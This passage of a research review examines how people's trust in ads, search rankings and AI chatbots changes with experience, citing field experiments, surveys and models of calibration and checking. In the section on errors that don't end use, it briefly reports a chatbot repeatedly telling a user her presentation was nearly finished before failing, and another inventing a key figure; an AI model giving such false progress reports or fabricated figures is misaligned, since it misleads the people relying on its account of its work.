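Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number of ads or to the way Google ranked them. In each case, average willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve described this fairly well:

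$$L(t) = L_\infty\,(1 - e^{-kt})$$

Here $L(t)$ is the learned change in willingness to click after $t$ days, and $L_\infty$ is the change once learning is complete. The rate $k$ determines how quickly people learn. They close half of the remaining gap in $0.69/k$ days and, if $k$ is small, roughly a fraction $k$ of it each day. With an illustrative $k$ of 0.03, half of the learning takes 23 days, and 93 per cent is complete after 90 days. With a $k$ of 0.01, half takes 69 days, and only 59 per cent is complete after 90.

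A single value of $k$ fitted all ten changes reasonably well, although the final levels differed. A common rate lets a company forecast the eventual change from a shorter study. If $k$ is 0.03, users will have completed 59 per cent of their learning after 30 days, so the eventual change should be about 1.7 times the change seen by then.

Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, show that the same curve follows from a simple rule of learning. Let $q_t$ be a person's willingness to click after $t$ ads, and let $b$ be the level it would eventually reach if she kept seeing ads of the same quality. Each ad moves her a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards that level:

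$$q_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,q_t + \lambda b$$

After $t$ ads, the total change is $(b-q_0)(1-(1-\lambda)^t)$, which is the exponential curve with $k = -\ln(1-\lambda)$ and time counted in ads instead of days.

This rule differs from the running tally in Guo and Yang's model, in which each new experience counts for less than the one before. With a tally, a person who has seen 1,000 bad ads needs 1,000 good ones to close half the gap between her estimate and the ads' new quality, and 3,000 to close three-quarters of it. With the exponential rule, closing three-quarters takes only twice as long as closing half, however many bad ads she saw before, because old experiences lose weight over time. If users learn this way, long experience with a tool doesn't stop them from noticing that it has improved.

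However, the curve describes the average of a population, as Hohnhold and colleagues point out, and individuals may learn differently. Suppose that each day 3 per cent of the people who still click on ads as often as before suddenly stop for good. The average would follow almost the same curve, even though nobody had changed gradually.

A stable average also doesn't prove that people's beliefs are accurate. Users' behaviour moved in the right direction when ads got better or worse, but the experiments don't show whether it moved far enough. Users might settle into ignoring many ads that would have helped them, or keep clicking on ads for overpriced products because they never see a cheaper offer.

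Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing its ad auction to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking, and it later halved the number of ads on its mobile results pages over two years. An internal presentation by Google (2023), published in the US antitrust case against the company, describes another set of changes that raised quality and sharply reduced the number of ads. Google lost a lot of revenue at first and took several months to recover it. Advertisers changing their bids may explain part of the recovery, so the recovery is weaker evidence about users than the controlled comparisons are.

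### How quickly different users learn

People who use a service every day seem to learn faster than occasional visitors. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, adapted Google's design to LinkedIn's mobile app. They varied the minimum gap between ads from three to nine feed items and kept ad quality the same. About a million members saw each fixed gap for roughly three months. A comparison pool of about 50 million saw the altered feed only 0.42 per cent of the time.

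Members became less likely to click on each ad when they saw more ads, and more likely to when they saw fewer. These learned changes were much smaller than the immediate ones. Daily users' click rates stayed nearly flat, which Yan and colleagues take to mean that these users adapted quickly and settled. Members who hadn't visited in the month before took much longer to reach similar behaviour. Most of the long-term effects were still growing after three months.

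This fits the idea that learning depends more on the number of encounters than on how much time has passed. It also means that one exponential curve can't describe everyone exactly. The average of fast and slow learners rises steeply at first and then keeps rising slowly for longer than a single rate would predict, so a forecast based on the first month would be too low.

People may learn within days when a change is easy to notice. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe an experiment on Microsoft's news page that changed a button to open a mail app instead of the Outlook website. Clicks on the button were 28 per cent higher than in the control group, but the difference shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because they expected the old result, then stopped once they learned that the button had changed. Microsoft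 ended the experiment early to avoid annoying users.

If the company had measured only the first day, it would have mistaken users' confusion for approval. Sadeghi and colleagues also warn that the people who have used a changed page on the most days are probably the most loyal users, so a trend across days of exposure can reflect differences between users rather than learning.

### Paying Google users to try Bing

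People who see search ads keep getting evidence about them, because the ads appear whether or not anyone clicks, but people get no evidence about a search engine they never open. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people get some experience with a search engine they hadn't been using.

The researchers recruited US adults through an online survey panel in spring 2024, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met further conditions, such as using one search engine consistently, and kept the extension installed to the end. Before the experiment, 96 per cent of participants did most of their searches on Google.

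Allcott and colleagues asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine and guided them through the settings. Only 1.2 per cent switched to Bing. Most chose Google, so confusing settings had not been keeping them there.

The researchers offered another group money to do at least 90 per cent of their searches on Bing for 14 days. When the offer was $10, 58 per cent of Google users switched. Two weeks later, with no more payment on offer, they too had to choose a default search engine. Their ratings of Bing's quality had risen substantially, by 0.6 standard deviations, and 33 per cent of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing.

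People who accept $10 to leave Google may be less attached to it than others, so comparing the 33 per cent directly with the 1.2 per cent could exaggerate the effect. A fairer comparison includes everyone who was offered the money. If those who refused stayed with Google, about 19 per cent of the whole group (33 per cent of 58 per cent) chose Bing after the trial. That is still far more than 1.2 per cent, and because people were assigned to groups at random, experience with Bing is the likely reason.

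Allcott and colleagues later asked some of the people who had stayed with Bing why they did, allowing more than one reason. Of these, 66 per cent said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. Correcting a mistaken belief may therefore explain only part of the effect, and some of it may come from familiarity or from learning to use Bing well.

Any mistaken belief had lasted because nothing challenged it. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that a person could avoid Bing without ever having had a bad experience with it, because Google was her browser's default and worked well enough. In the control group, each search engine's share stayed steady throughout the experiment. To someone who saw only the usage logs, those users would have seemed to know what they wanted, but many might have chosen differently after using the other search engine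 for two weeks.

Bing users' opinions changed much less when they tried Google. Most of them had probably used it before, so they had less to learn.

The higher ratings don't by themselves prove that people ended up with accurate beliefs. Allcott and colleagues assume in their economic model that users know a search engine's true quality after two weeks' experience, and that people either judge the untried one correctly or underestimate it. Under these assumptions, a typical user of Google's Chrome browser would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before having tried it, and $2.99 afterwards. This 21-cent difference could change many people's choices only because they hardly cared which search engine they used. Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing the underestimation, the inattention and the effort of switching would together benefit the average consumer by only about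 $6 a year.

The experiment covered only searches on computers, and the participants were younger and more educated than US adults overall. People might be less likely to switch search engines on phones, where changing the default can take more effort.

### Staying without choosing

Continued use is a poor sign of trust when people have forgotten they can switch. Allcott and colleagues offered a third group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for only two days, and 81 per cent accepted. After the two days, participants received no more instructions.

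Two-thirds of those who switched were still using Bing after one week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. Experience explains some of this, since 38 per cent of those who stayed said they preferred Bing. But 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. This suggests that about one in five of all those who switched were still using Bing after two months without having decided to.

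From the full experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34 per cent of users never pay attention to the choice of search engine, and that the effort of switching hardly matters. These inattentive users can keep relying on the same search engine even after learning something about its quality. For example, a user might come to think that Google or Bing is better, but keep using whichever one her browser offers by default.

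### Trust in the order of results

Users also place a more specific kind of trust in a search engine's ranking. They seldom read all ten links on a page, so they rely on the engine to put the best one near the top. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tested this reliance in *In Google we trust* (2007) by tracking college students' eyes as they searched. Some students saw Google's results in their normal order, while others saw the top two swapped or the whole list of ten reversed.

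The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant. They examined pages with worse results more closely but still did less well on them. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, similarly found that when the right result was low on the page, people searched longer and found it less often, especially if they were looking for information rather than a particular website.

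A later replication suggests that people do not follow the order of results blindly. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 German students in 2016. In the normal order, the top link received about 80 per cent of first clicks. When the researchers reversed the order, putting that link at the bottom, it still received about half. Students with reversed pages spent 38 seconds looking at the results of each search, while those with normal pages spent 17. Whether students clicked a link depended mainly on its relevance, though its position influenced where they looked.

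The two experiments can't show that anyone learned to trust Google less, although the title of the replication implies that trust had declined. They tested different people in different countries, and many of the German students were studying library and information management. With 25 participants in three groups, chance could also explain part of the difference.

Favouring the top link is reasonable when the ranking is good, because it saves time and a user who read all ten descriptions before every click would usually choose the same page. It becomes over-reliance when the ranking is poor and the user doesn't notice.

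Allcott and colleagues tested reversed results outside the laboratory. For half of the Google users in the $10 group, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These users rated the relevance of Bing's results and its overall quality significantly lower than the others did. But the reversal reduced Bing's share of users by only 3.4 percentage points, an estimate compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of 9 points. Opinions of Bing changed while behaviour barely did, unlike in the colour-judging experiment by Holland and colleagues, where behaviour changed and stated trust stayed level.

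In the ad experiments, users did change their behaviour in response to quality, and the size of the decision may explain the difference. A user can skip one bad ad without losing anything and click on the next good one. To act on a low opinion of a search engine's results, she has to give up the whole service or read every page of results more carefully.

### When a summary replaces the list

The eye-tracking studies used pages that contained only links, whereas a results page may now begin with an answer written by AI. What people learned about the order of links may not carry over to these summaries, because the feedback is different. With a list, a user can compare several descriptions, and she usually notices a bad link when she opens it. If she reads only the single answer in a summary, she may never see the page that would have contradicted it.

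Suppose one summary in ten contains an error and a user checks one in ten against its source. If she chooses which to check at random and catches every error in those, she will find an average of one error per 100 summaries. At five summaries a day, she would find her first error after 20 days on average, and by then she would have read about ten summaries with errors.

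## How has trust in chatbots moved over months of real use?

A chatbot usually gives a single answer, like an AI summary at the top of a results page, so its users also miss many of its errors. Studies of real users disagree on whether their trust has risen or fallen. In a ten-month panel study, people became less willing to hand tasks to AI. In a series of monthly surveys, trust in AI rose slightly. When researchers followed two groups of young adults for a few weeks or less, some came to trust the tool more and others less.

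### Ten months of surveys in the United States

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute, surveyed a group of Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025. According to its project page, *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, the study aimed to find out how people's trust in AI, confidence in their own abilities and willingness to use AI develop together. Most participants already used AI. According to Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, participants answered questions about their favourite chatbot, such as how useful and creepy they found it and how much they trusted it. They also said whether they would let AI make decisions and which tasks they intended to hand over.

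About half of the participants left before the end. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) lists 1,007 people in the first survey, 768 in the second and 514 in the sixth. Ehrhardt's analysis includes 434 of those 514. Those who stayed were slightly older on average than the original group and had slightly less education and income.

The share of AI users in the panel rose from 76 to 89 per cent, but dropout could explain the whole increase. If 60 per cent of the users and 23 per cent of the non-users had stayed, the share would have risen just as much even if nobody had started using AI. Henestrosa also notes that the team focused on users and excluded non-users who did not intend to start using it.

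WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarises a six-survey study that matches this panel in size, length and country. Over ten months, people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI more were consistently more willing to do both, as were those who saw it as more human-like. This second-hand account is weaker evidence than the researchers' own analysis would be.

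The summary interprets the decline as calibration, meaning that people learned where they could trust AI. That may be right, but the decline could have other causes. Someone who stops asking a chatbot to write birthday messages may still think it writes them well but prefer to use her own words. Someone who tells it less about herself may be worried about privacy rather than accuracy. Novelty also wears off, perhaps sooner for personal tasks than for work, which has to be done whether or not people enjoy using the tool.

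Willingness to delegate is an imperfect measure of trust. Ehrhardt's doctoral research, described in IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), found that people often consider AI less trustworthy and riskier than human experts but still prefer it in some situations. It also found that people who trust and accept AI do not automatically hand tasks over to it.

### A warmer image and slightly more trust

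In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" to study how their picture of AI changed. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, with a new sample each time. People's metaphors included a calculator, a fairy godmother and an uncle who is right half the time.

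The researchers used language models to score 11,790 of these metaphors. They measured human-likeness by having a model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in a sentence such as "AI is a teacher". For warmth and competence, they calculated how close each metaphor was in meaning to words that people associate with those qualities.

Perceived human-likeness rose by 34 per cent over the period and perceived warmth by 41 per cent, while perceived competence fell by 8 per cent. People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. The rise in warmth does not show that trust rose by the same amount. The warmth score runs from −1 to 1, so a small change in a low average can look large as a percentage.

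Changes in the sample may account for some of the rise in warmth. The share of white participants fell from 74 per cent in the first month to just over 60 per cent in the last months, and non-white participants tended to give warmer and more human-like metaphors. Cheng and colleagues consider their samples nationally representative overall.

The researchers also measured trust directly, and it rose much less than one might expect from the metaphor scores. After they adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and experience with AI tools, trust rose over the whole period by about a tenth of the difference in trust between people with the least and the most experience. Willingness to adopt AI rose by about an eighth of the difference in willingness between those groups.

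The trust score combined three statements: that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe and secure to use. Someone who came to think AI more accurate but worse for society could have the same score as before. People's trust in AI's answers may therefore have changed more than the score, which rose only slightly.

Participants who described AI in warmer terms trusted it more, but this doesn't show that a person who comes to see AI as warmer will then trust it more. Klein and Utz's *Tool or Social Actor?* tested a similar idea with four of the IWM surveys. At any one time, people who saw AI as a social actor, not just a tool, found it more credible, apparently because it seemed more intelligent, more enjoyable and more like a real presence. But changes within the same person from survey to survey did not support this explanation.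 The surveys were two months apart, so they could have missed an effect that lasted only days or weeks.

### Young adults who moved in opposite directions

My AI is a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) followed 27 Swedish and Norwegian users aged 20 to 30 for four weeks in 2024. The participants had little experience with My AI and used it however they liked. They answered open questions after one week, halfway through and at the end, and 25 completed all three surveys.

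Most users found My AI good enough for recipes, recommendations and ideas, and one successfully cooked carbonara from its instructions. Many did not want to rely on it for scientific or other factual questions because it gave no sources. Their trust varied by task, so it had some specificity in Lee and See's sense. However, a lack of sources doesn't prove that the answers were wrong.

By the end of the study, some participants found it more natural to ask My AI questions and had discovered new uses for it. Others had become more critical of its accuracy, its advertising or its secrecy about data, and several said they would stop using it. People who used My AI for search were often disappointed, while those who used it for company tolerated more mistakes.

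Landerberg and colleagues conclude that trust "did not converge toward acceptance or rejection", meaning that users did not come to agree with one another. This does not show whether each user's trust moved closer to My AI's actual reliability, and a user who judged that reliability accurately could have ended up either accepting or rejecting the tool. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, so the balance between acceptance and rejection may not hold for Snapchat users in general.

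Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, found a similar split among people given the same task. They studied 71 computer science students in California who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. About half had never used it. In an 80-minute class, an instructor explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot's features and pointed out some of its errors. The students tried Copilot on a small exercise in the class, then had ten days to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

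After the class, 49.3 per cent of the students said their trust had risen and 16.9 per cent said it had fallen. After the project, 39.4 per cent reported a rise and 36.6 per cent a fall. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen after the class, 17 reported another rise after the project and 14 reported a fall.

Students who trusted Copilot more after the project most often mentioned correct code. Those who trusted it less mentioned incorrect code and having to do parts of the work themselves. Some said it couldn't find the right file among the program's 128. Programmers can run their code and see whether it works, so these students had better feedback than most chatbot users. Their experiences probably also differed from one another, because Copilot's output depends on what a programmer asks and can vary even for the same question.

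Three-quarters of the students said their trust had changed, but average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 3.08 to 3.15 out of 5 during the project.

The ratings also differed from what students said about their own trust. After the class, almost three times as many students said their trust had risen as said it had fallen, yet average agreement with "I trust GitHub Copilot's output" slipped from 3.18 to 3.06, a change that could be due to chance. Agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next rose most, from 2.59 to 3.58. Some students may have meant that they could predict Copilot better when they said they trusted it more. Users who can predict a tool's failures can rely on it more safely, even if they don't expect it to fail less often.

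Something similar may happen to experienced workers. Kahr and colleagues studied logistics experts who worked with an AI planning system over a long period. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, the experts came to trust the system even though they recognised its imperfections, and their trust also depended on its transparency and consistency. However, the system was not a chatbot, and logistics experts can judge a plan better than most people can judge a chatbot's medical advice.

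### Trust in answers and opinions about AI

Americans use chatbots more than they did two years ago, but many have become more worried about AI's effect on society. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49 per cent of US adults said they used chatbots, compared with 33 per cent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Yet 40 per cent expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and only 16 per cent expected it to do good.

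People are more positive about their own use of chatbots than about AI's effects on society. In the Pew survey, 28 per cent of all adults said chatbots helped keep them informed, and 5 per cent said chatbots made them less informed. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so these figures are equivalent to roughly 57 and 10 per cent of users. People can find a chatbot's answers useful and still expect AI to destroy jobs or expose personal data, so their opinion of AI's social effects is weak evidence of how much they trust the answers.

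Opinions of AI in general can worsen while opinions of its advice improve, even within one survey. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent. But since 2023, the share who think AI gives worse advice than people do has fallen by 5 percentage points for medical advice and 6 for financial advice. Most of this shift was towards the view that AI does about as well as people, not better.

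The change was greatest among adults under 30, 47 per cent of whom now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. Younger adults are also more likely to use chatbots, with Pew Research Center finding that 57 per cent of people under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of older people. But the Gallup questions concern AI's effects and the companies behind it, so the answers don't show whether young people lost trust in chatbots after trying them. In the same survey, adults under 30 also became much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

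Questions about news come closer to measuring trust in answers. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15 per cent of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. Of those who ever got news this way, 57 per cent said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. So news use grew even though many users had noticed errors. But the people who noticed errors may not be the ones who increased their use, and calculating the share of errors that users noticed would require knowing how many the chatbots made.

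Weekly use of generative AI also rose across six countries, from 18 per cent of people in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). In 2026, the Reuters Institute found that 10 per cent of people worldwide used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent.

The share of people who trust chatbots with news depends on which respondents are counted. Citing the institute's 2026 report, The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts it at 44 per cent of active users, while Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* puts it at 20 per cent of all respondents. If the active users are the 10 per cent who get news from chatbots each week, only about 17 per cent of everyone else trusts the answers. The difference doesn't show that using chatbots builds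 trust, because people who already trusted them are more likely to use them.

### How trust can rise and fall at the same time

Most of these results are compatible, because the researchers asked different questions of different people.

| People | What researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, mostly AI users, surveyed repeatedly for ten months | Willingness to delegate to AI | Fell, mainly for personal tasks |
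| A new sample of US adults each month | Belief that AI is accurate, beneficial and safe | Rose slightly |
| 71 students on a ten-day project | Trust in Copilot | Rose for 39%, fell for 37% |
| US adults, 2025 to 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | Fell from 31% to 27% |
| US adults, 2023 to 2026 | Belief that AI gives worse medical advice than people | Fell by 5 percentage points |

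The same people can come to trust AI more in one respect and less in another. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study with three rounds of questions, participants became more confident that AI could solve tasks reliably but more cautious about the safety of their data. The share who considered using AI in high-stakes academic work to be cheating fell from 67 to 39 per cent between the first and second rounds, then rose to 70 per cent in the third. If the researchers had stopped after two rounds, they would have reported a large change in attitudes and missed its reversal.

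New users can also lower average trust while existing users become more trusting. Suppose that 33 of 100 adults use a chatbot and rate their trust at 7 out of 10 on average. Two years later their average is 7.2, but 16 new, more cautious users have joined them, with an average of 5. The average for all 49 users is then about 6.5. The user numbers in this example follow the Pew figures, but the ratings are invented. A survey that drew a new sample each time would show trust among users falling, while a panel study of the original users would show it rising.

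### When the tool changes

A chatbot's reliability can change a great deal during a study. The testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that the model, released in November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks. Few people will have used all four, since companies often offer several models for different purposes. But someone who has used the same app for a year may have based their opinion of it mostly on models it no longer runs.

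Frequent updates leave users little time to learn how reliable each version is. At one new model every 12 days, a user who asks one tax question a day gets 12 answers from each. If she recognises one error in five, she has a 22 per cent chance of noticing any error from a version that is right 90 per cent of the time, and a 39 per cent chance with one that is right 80 per cent of the time. Whichever version she used, she would probably notice no errors, although one makes twice as many as the other.

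When a tool improves steadily, even a user who sees every result will trust it slightly too little. Suppose each use moves her trust a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the tool's current reliability, as in the model of learning about ads by Khosravi and colleagues, while the tool's reliability rises by $g$ per use. The gap between them stops growing when each use closes as much of it as the improvement opens:

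$$\lambda \times \text{gap} = g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{g}{\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the tool improves by 10 percentage points a year, a daily user will settle about half a point behind the tool and a weekly user about 4 points behind, because the tool improves more between weekly uses. Someone who weights all her past experience equally will be about 5 points behind after a year, however often she uses the tool, and will fall further behind if it keeps improving. These gaps are small compared with the effect of errors that users never notice.

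Real updates are more uneven than this. A new version may be better at mathematics and worse at following instructions, so what a user has learned about the tool may still hold for one task but not for another. She may not know it has changed, because the app can keep the same name and appearance.

The IWM researchers planned their surveys around such a change. They chose the United States partly because Apple was about to add AI features to its devices there, and they expected many participants to encounter them. This increased the chance of seeing attitudes change, but it also makes the cause harder to identify. Someone who trusted AI less in July 2025 than in September 2024 might have learned more about the same chatbot, switched to a different one, or disliked an unrelated feature on her phone.

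The longer a study lasts, the more its results reflect changes in the tool as well as what users have learned. The assistant probably changed little during the ten days of the Copilot project, so differences in trust are more likely to reflect what each student experienced.

### Why a change in trust does not establish calibration

Suppose a panel study finds that users expected 85 per cent of a chatbot's answers to be right at the start of the year and 75 per cent at the end. That change in trust could be an improvement or a mistake, depending on how accurate the chatbot was.

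| Actual accuracy at start | Actual accuracy at end | Users' error at start | Users' error at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 15 points too high | 5 points too high |
| 70% | 75% | 15 points too high | None |
| 80% | 90% | 5 points too high | 15 points too low |
| 90% | 90% | 5 points too low | 15 points too low |

When accuracy stayed at 70 per cent or rose to 75, users' trust became better calibrated. When accuracy rose from 80 to 90 per cent, users went from trusting the chatbot slightly too much to far too little. The trust ratings are identical in every case, so telling the cases apart requires a record of the chatbot's accuracy.

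Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about their use of AI for ten kinds of work. They said they had used 66 per cent of its outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and had heavily reworked or redone 5 per cent. Like any acceptance rate, the 66 per cent figure doesn't show whether the outputs they accepted were the good ones.

To measure how accurate the chatbot is for each participant, researchers would need to save a sample of that person's real questions, with permission, and have experts grade the answers in every survey round.

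The Copilot project would have been a good place to start comparing trust with accuracy, because researchers can test code by running it. They could have counted how many of Copilot's suggestions worked for each student and compared that with the change in the student's trust. Without that count, it's unclear whether a student who lost trust judged Copilot correctly or overreacted to one bad session.

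## Why do people keep relying on a chatbot they know makes mistakes, and do they check it?

People who keep using a chatbot after noticing its mistakes may still have learned from them. They may have decided that it helps them more than it harms them, and they may catch the serious errors by checking. Studies of everyday users provide good evidence that people decide the chatbot is helpful on balance, but weaker evidence that they check its answers well.

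### Errors that don't end use

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. In spring 2025, participants recorded short videos about their experiences with AI, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, meaning they felt more able to shape their own lives. One man had learned enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians were competent.

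Serious errors seldom changed how much these people used AI. Rhonda, who owns a small business in the US, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. Yet she said "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore". She credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, which mattered more to her than the chatbot's failure.

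Others had never expected accuracy. Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Dagmar, a lawyer in Germany, used chatbots for translation in her practice although she struggled to tell their right results from their wrong ones.

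The choice of participants partly explains this tolerance of errors. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who were using a chatbot every day, so the sample excluded anyone who had quit after a bad mistake. People in interviews also give their own explanations for their behaviour, and these may not be the actual causes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded the research, and Google makes one of the chatbots that participants used.

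### Is trust beside the point?

Beacock and colleagues conclude that traditional models of trust may no longer explain how people use chatbots. They question two assumptions that date back to 1980s research on simpler machines: that people need a certain level of reliability before they will adopt a machine, and that trust grows step by step with good performance and shrinks with failures. Their participants described an early surge of enthusiasm that later failures barely reduced. They weighed what they gained from the chatbot against the possible consequences of an error, rather than deciding whether to trust it.

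Continued use despite known errors is a good objection to any model in which errors automatically reduce use. It is a weaker objection to Lee and See's account, in which trust is only one influence on reliance. A person can expect a chatbot to be wrong three times in ten and still use it all day if the errors do little harm and the right answers are useful.

To weigh gains against errors, people also have to estimate how often errors happen, and that estimate is a large part of what researchers mean by trust. Teddy, a salesman in the US, said a small chance of a wrong answer was worth taking when a mistake would do little damage. His rule works only if the chance really is small. Sal's low expectations may have been accurate, but they didn't lead him to check the invented figure.

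*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) makes a more fundamental objection to treating reliance as an amount that should match the tool's accuracy. A student who writes an essay with a chatbot doesn't get a single recommendation to accept or reject, and she gets no signal of whether a paragraph is right. The paper therefore treats reliance as a set of different behaviours. That makes sense for style or structure, but an essay may also contain dates, quotations and references, which are right or wrong whether or not anyone tells the student.

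The benefits can be as hard to judge as the errors. Charmaine, a participant in Singapore, attributed her rapid career growth and higher pay partly to the emails that AI helped her write, but she can't know how her career would have gone without it. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. The paper on academic writing cites an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which writers with AI help improved their essays more than comparison groups did but didn't learn more. A student who sees their essay improve may not realize this until an exam.

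The people who felt they gained most from AI may also have risked the most harm from its mistakes. Participants with unpredictable lives and little support tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and with fewer limits. Angela, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, consulted a chatbot about her grief, her diet and her relationship. Nathan, a teacher with a stable life and a close circle of friends, mostly used one for proofreading and lesson plans. An error in a lesson plan is easier to correct than bad advice about a medical condition.

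### When a check is worth the time

Continued use is compatible with good calibration if people check answers where it matters. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong one, $c$ the cost of a check and $d$ the share of wrong answers that a check would expose. If a check that exposes an error prevents the whole loss, and checks never make the user reject a right answer, a check is worthwhile when

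$$(1-p)\,d\,L > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad L > \frac{c}{(1-p)\,d}$$

The table applies this to a check that takes three minutes, with losses also measured in time.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Share of errors a check exposes | Check if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 38 minutes |
| 90% | 20% | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 98% | 80% | 3 hours 8 minutes |
| 98% | 20% | 12 hours 30 minutes |

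Leaving most answers unchecked can be sensible. If a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, a user should look up a drug dose or a legal citation but doesn't need to check a joke for a birthday card.

The rule fails when she misjudges how often the chatbot is wrong. If she notices only one error in five, a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time seems right 98 per cent of the time. She will then skip a three-minute check even when a wrong answer could waste two hours of her time, although checking would save her almost ten minutes per answer on average. Skipping the check also makes her less likely to discover her misjudgement, as in the loop between trust and checking described earlier.

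### What people say they do

Most Americans know that chatbots make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18 per cent said rarely and 2 per cent said never. Users and non-users were about equally aware of mistakes.

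The survey also asked people to say in their own words whether, why and how they checked the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 669 (75 per cent) said they checked at least some of the time. How often they checked is less clear. Only 13 per cent said they always did, while 28 per cent simply said yes, which could be true of someone who checks one answer in 50. People may also have overstated how careful they were, since checking sounds responsible.

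People meant different things by "checking". A quarter of those who answered mentioned comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine or the links the chatbot supplied. A few compared several AI tools or asked an expert. Others reread the text for grammar, tone or relevance, which can improve an email but won't expose a plausible but false date.

Many of the reasons fit the cost-benefit rule. People checked when the subject was important, when they were answerable for the work, or when a mistake would embarrass them in front of a client. Some had learned caution from experience, such as receiving references that didn't exist. People who skipped checking often said that they used AI only for fun or that checking would use up the time it saved.

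Other reasons for not checking suggest misplaced trust. One person never checked because the AI "has access to the entire internet", but it can still make things up. Another checked at first but came to trust the answers after long use. That trust may have been justified if the early checks were thorough and found few errors, but not if they missed errors that were there.

About 11 per cent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This saves time, but Kelley and colleagues warn that it lets through errors that are hard to spot. If a chatbot makes ten errors and three look odd, a user who checks only odd-looking answers will catch at most three. She will probably catch fewer on unfamiliar subjects, where fewer errors look odd to her.

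### What people do when they can check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers instead of asking them about it. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers each participant saw were wrong. A button opened a Google search, and participants could also visit any other website or AI tool. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

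Checking depended more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one website other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, 54 did so for only some questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open one.

Participants were about as likely to open a website to check the chatbot's answer when it was right as when it was wrong. They checked more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this judgement was a poor guide, leading them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

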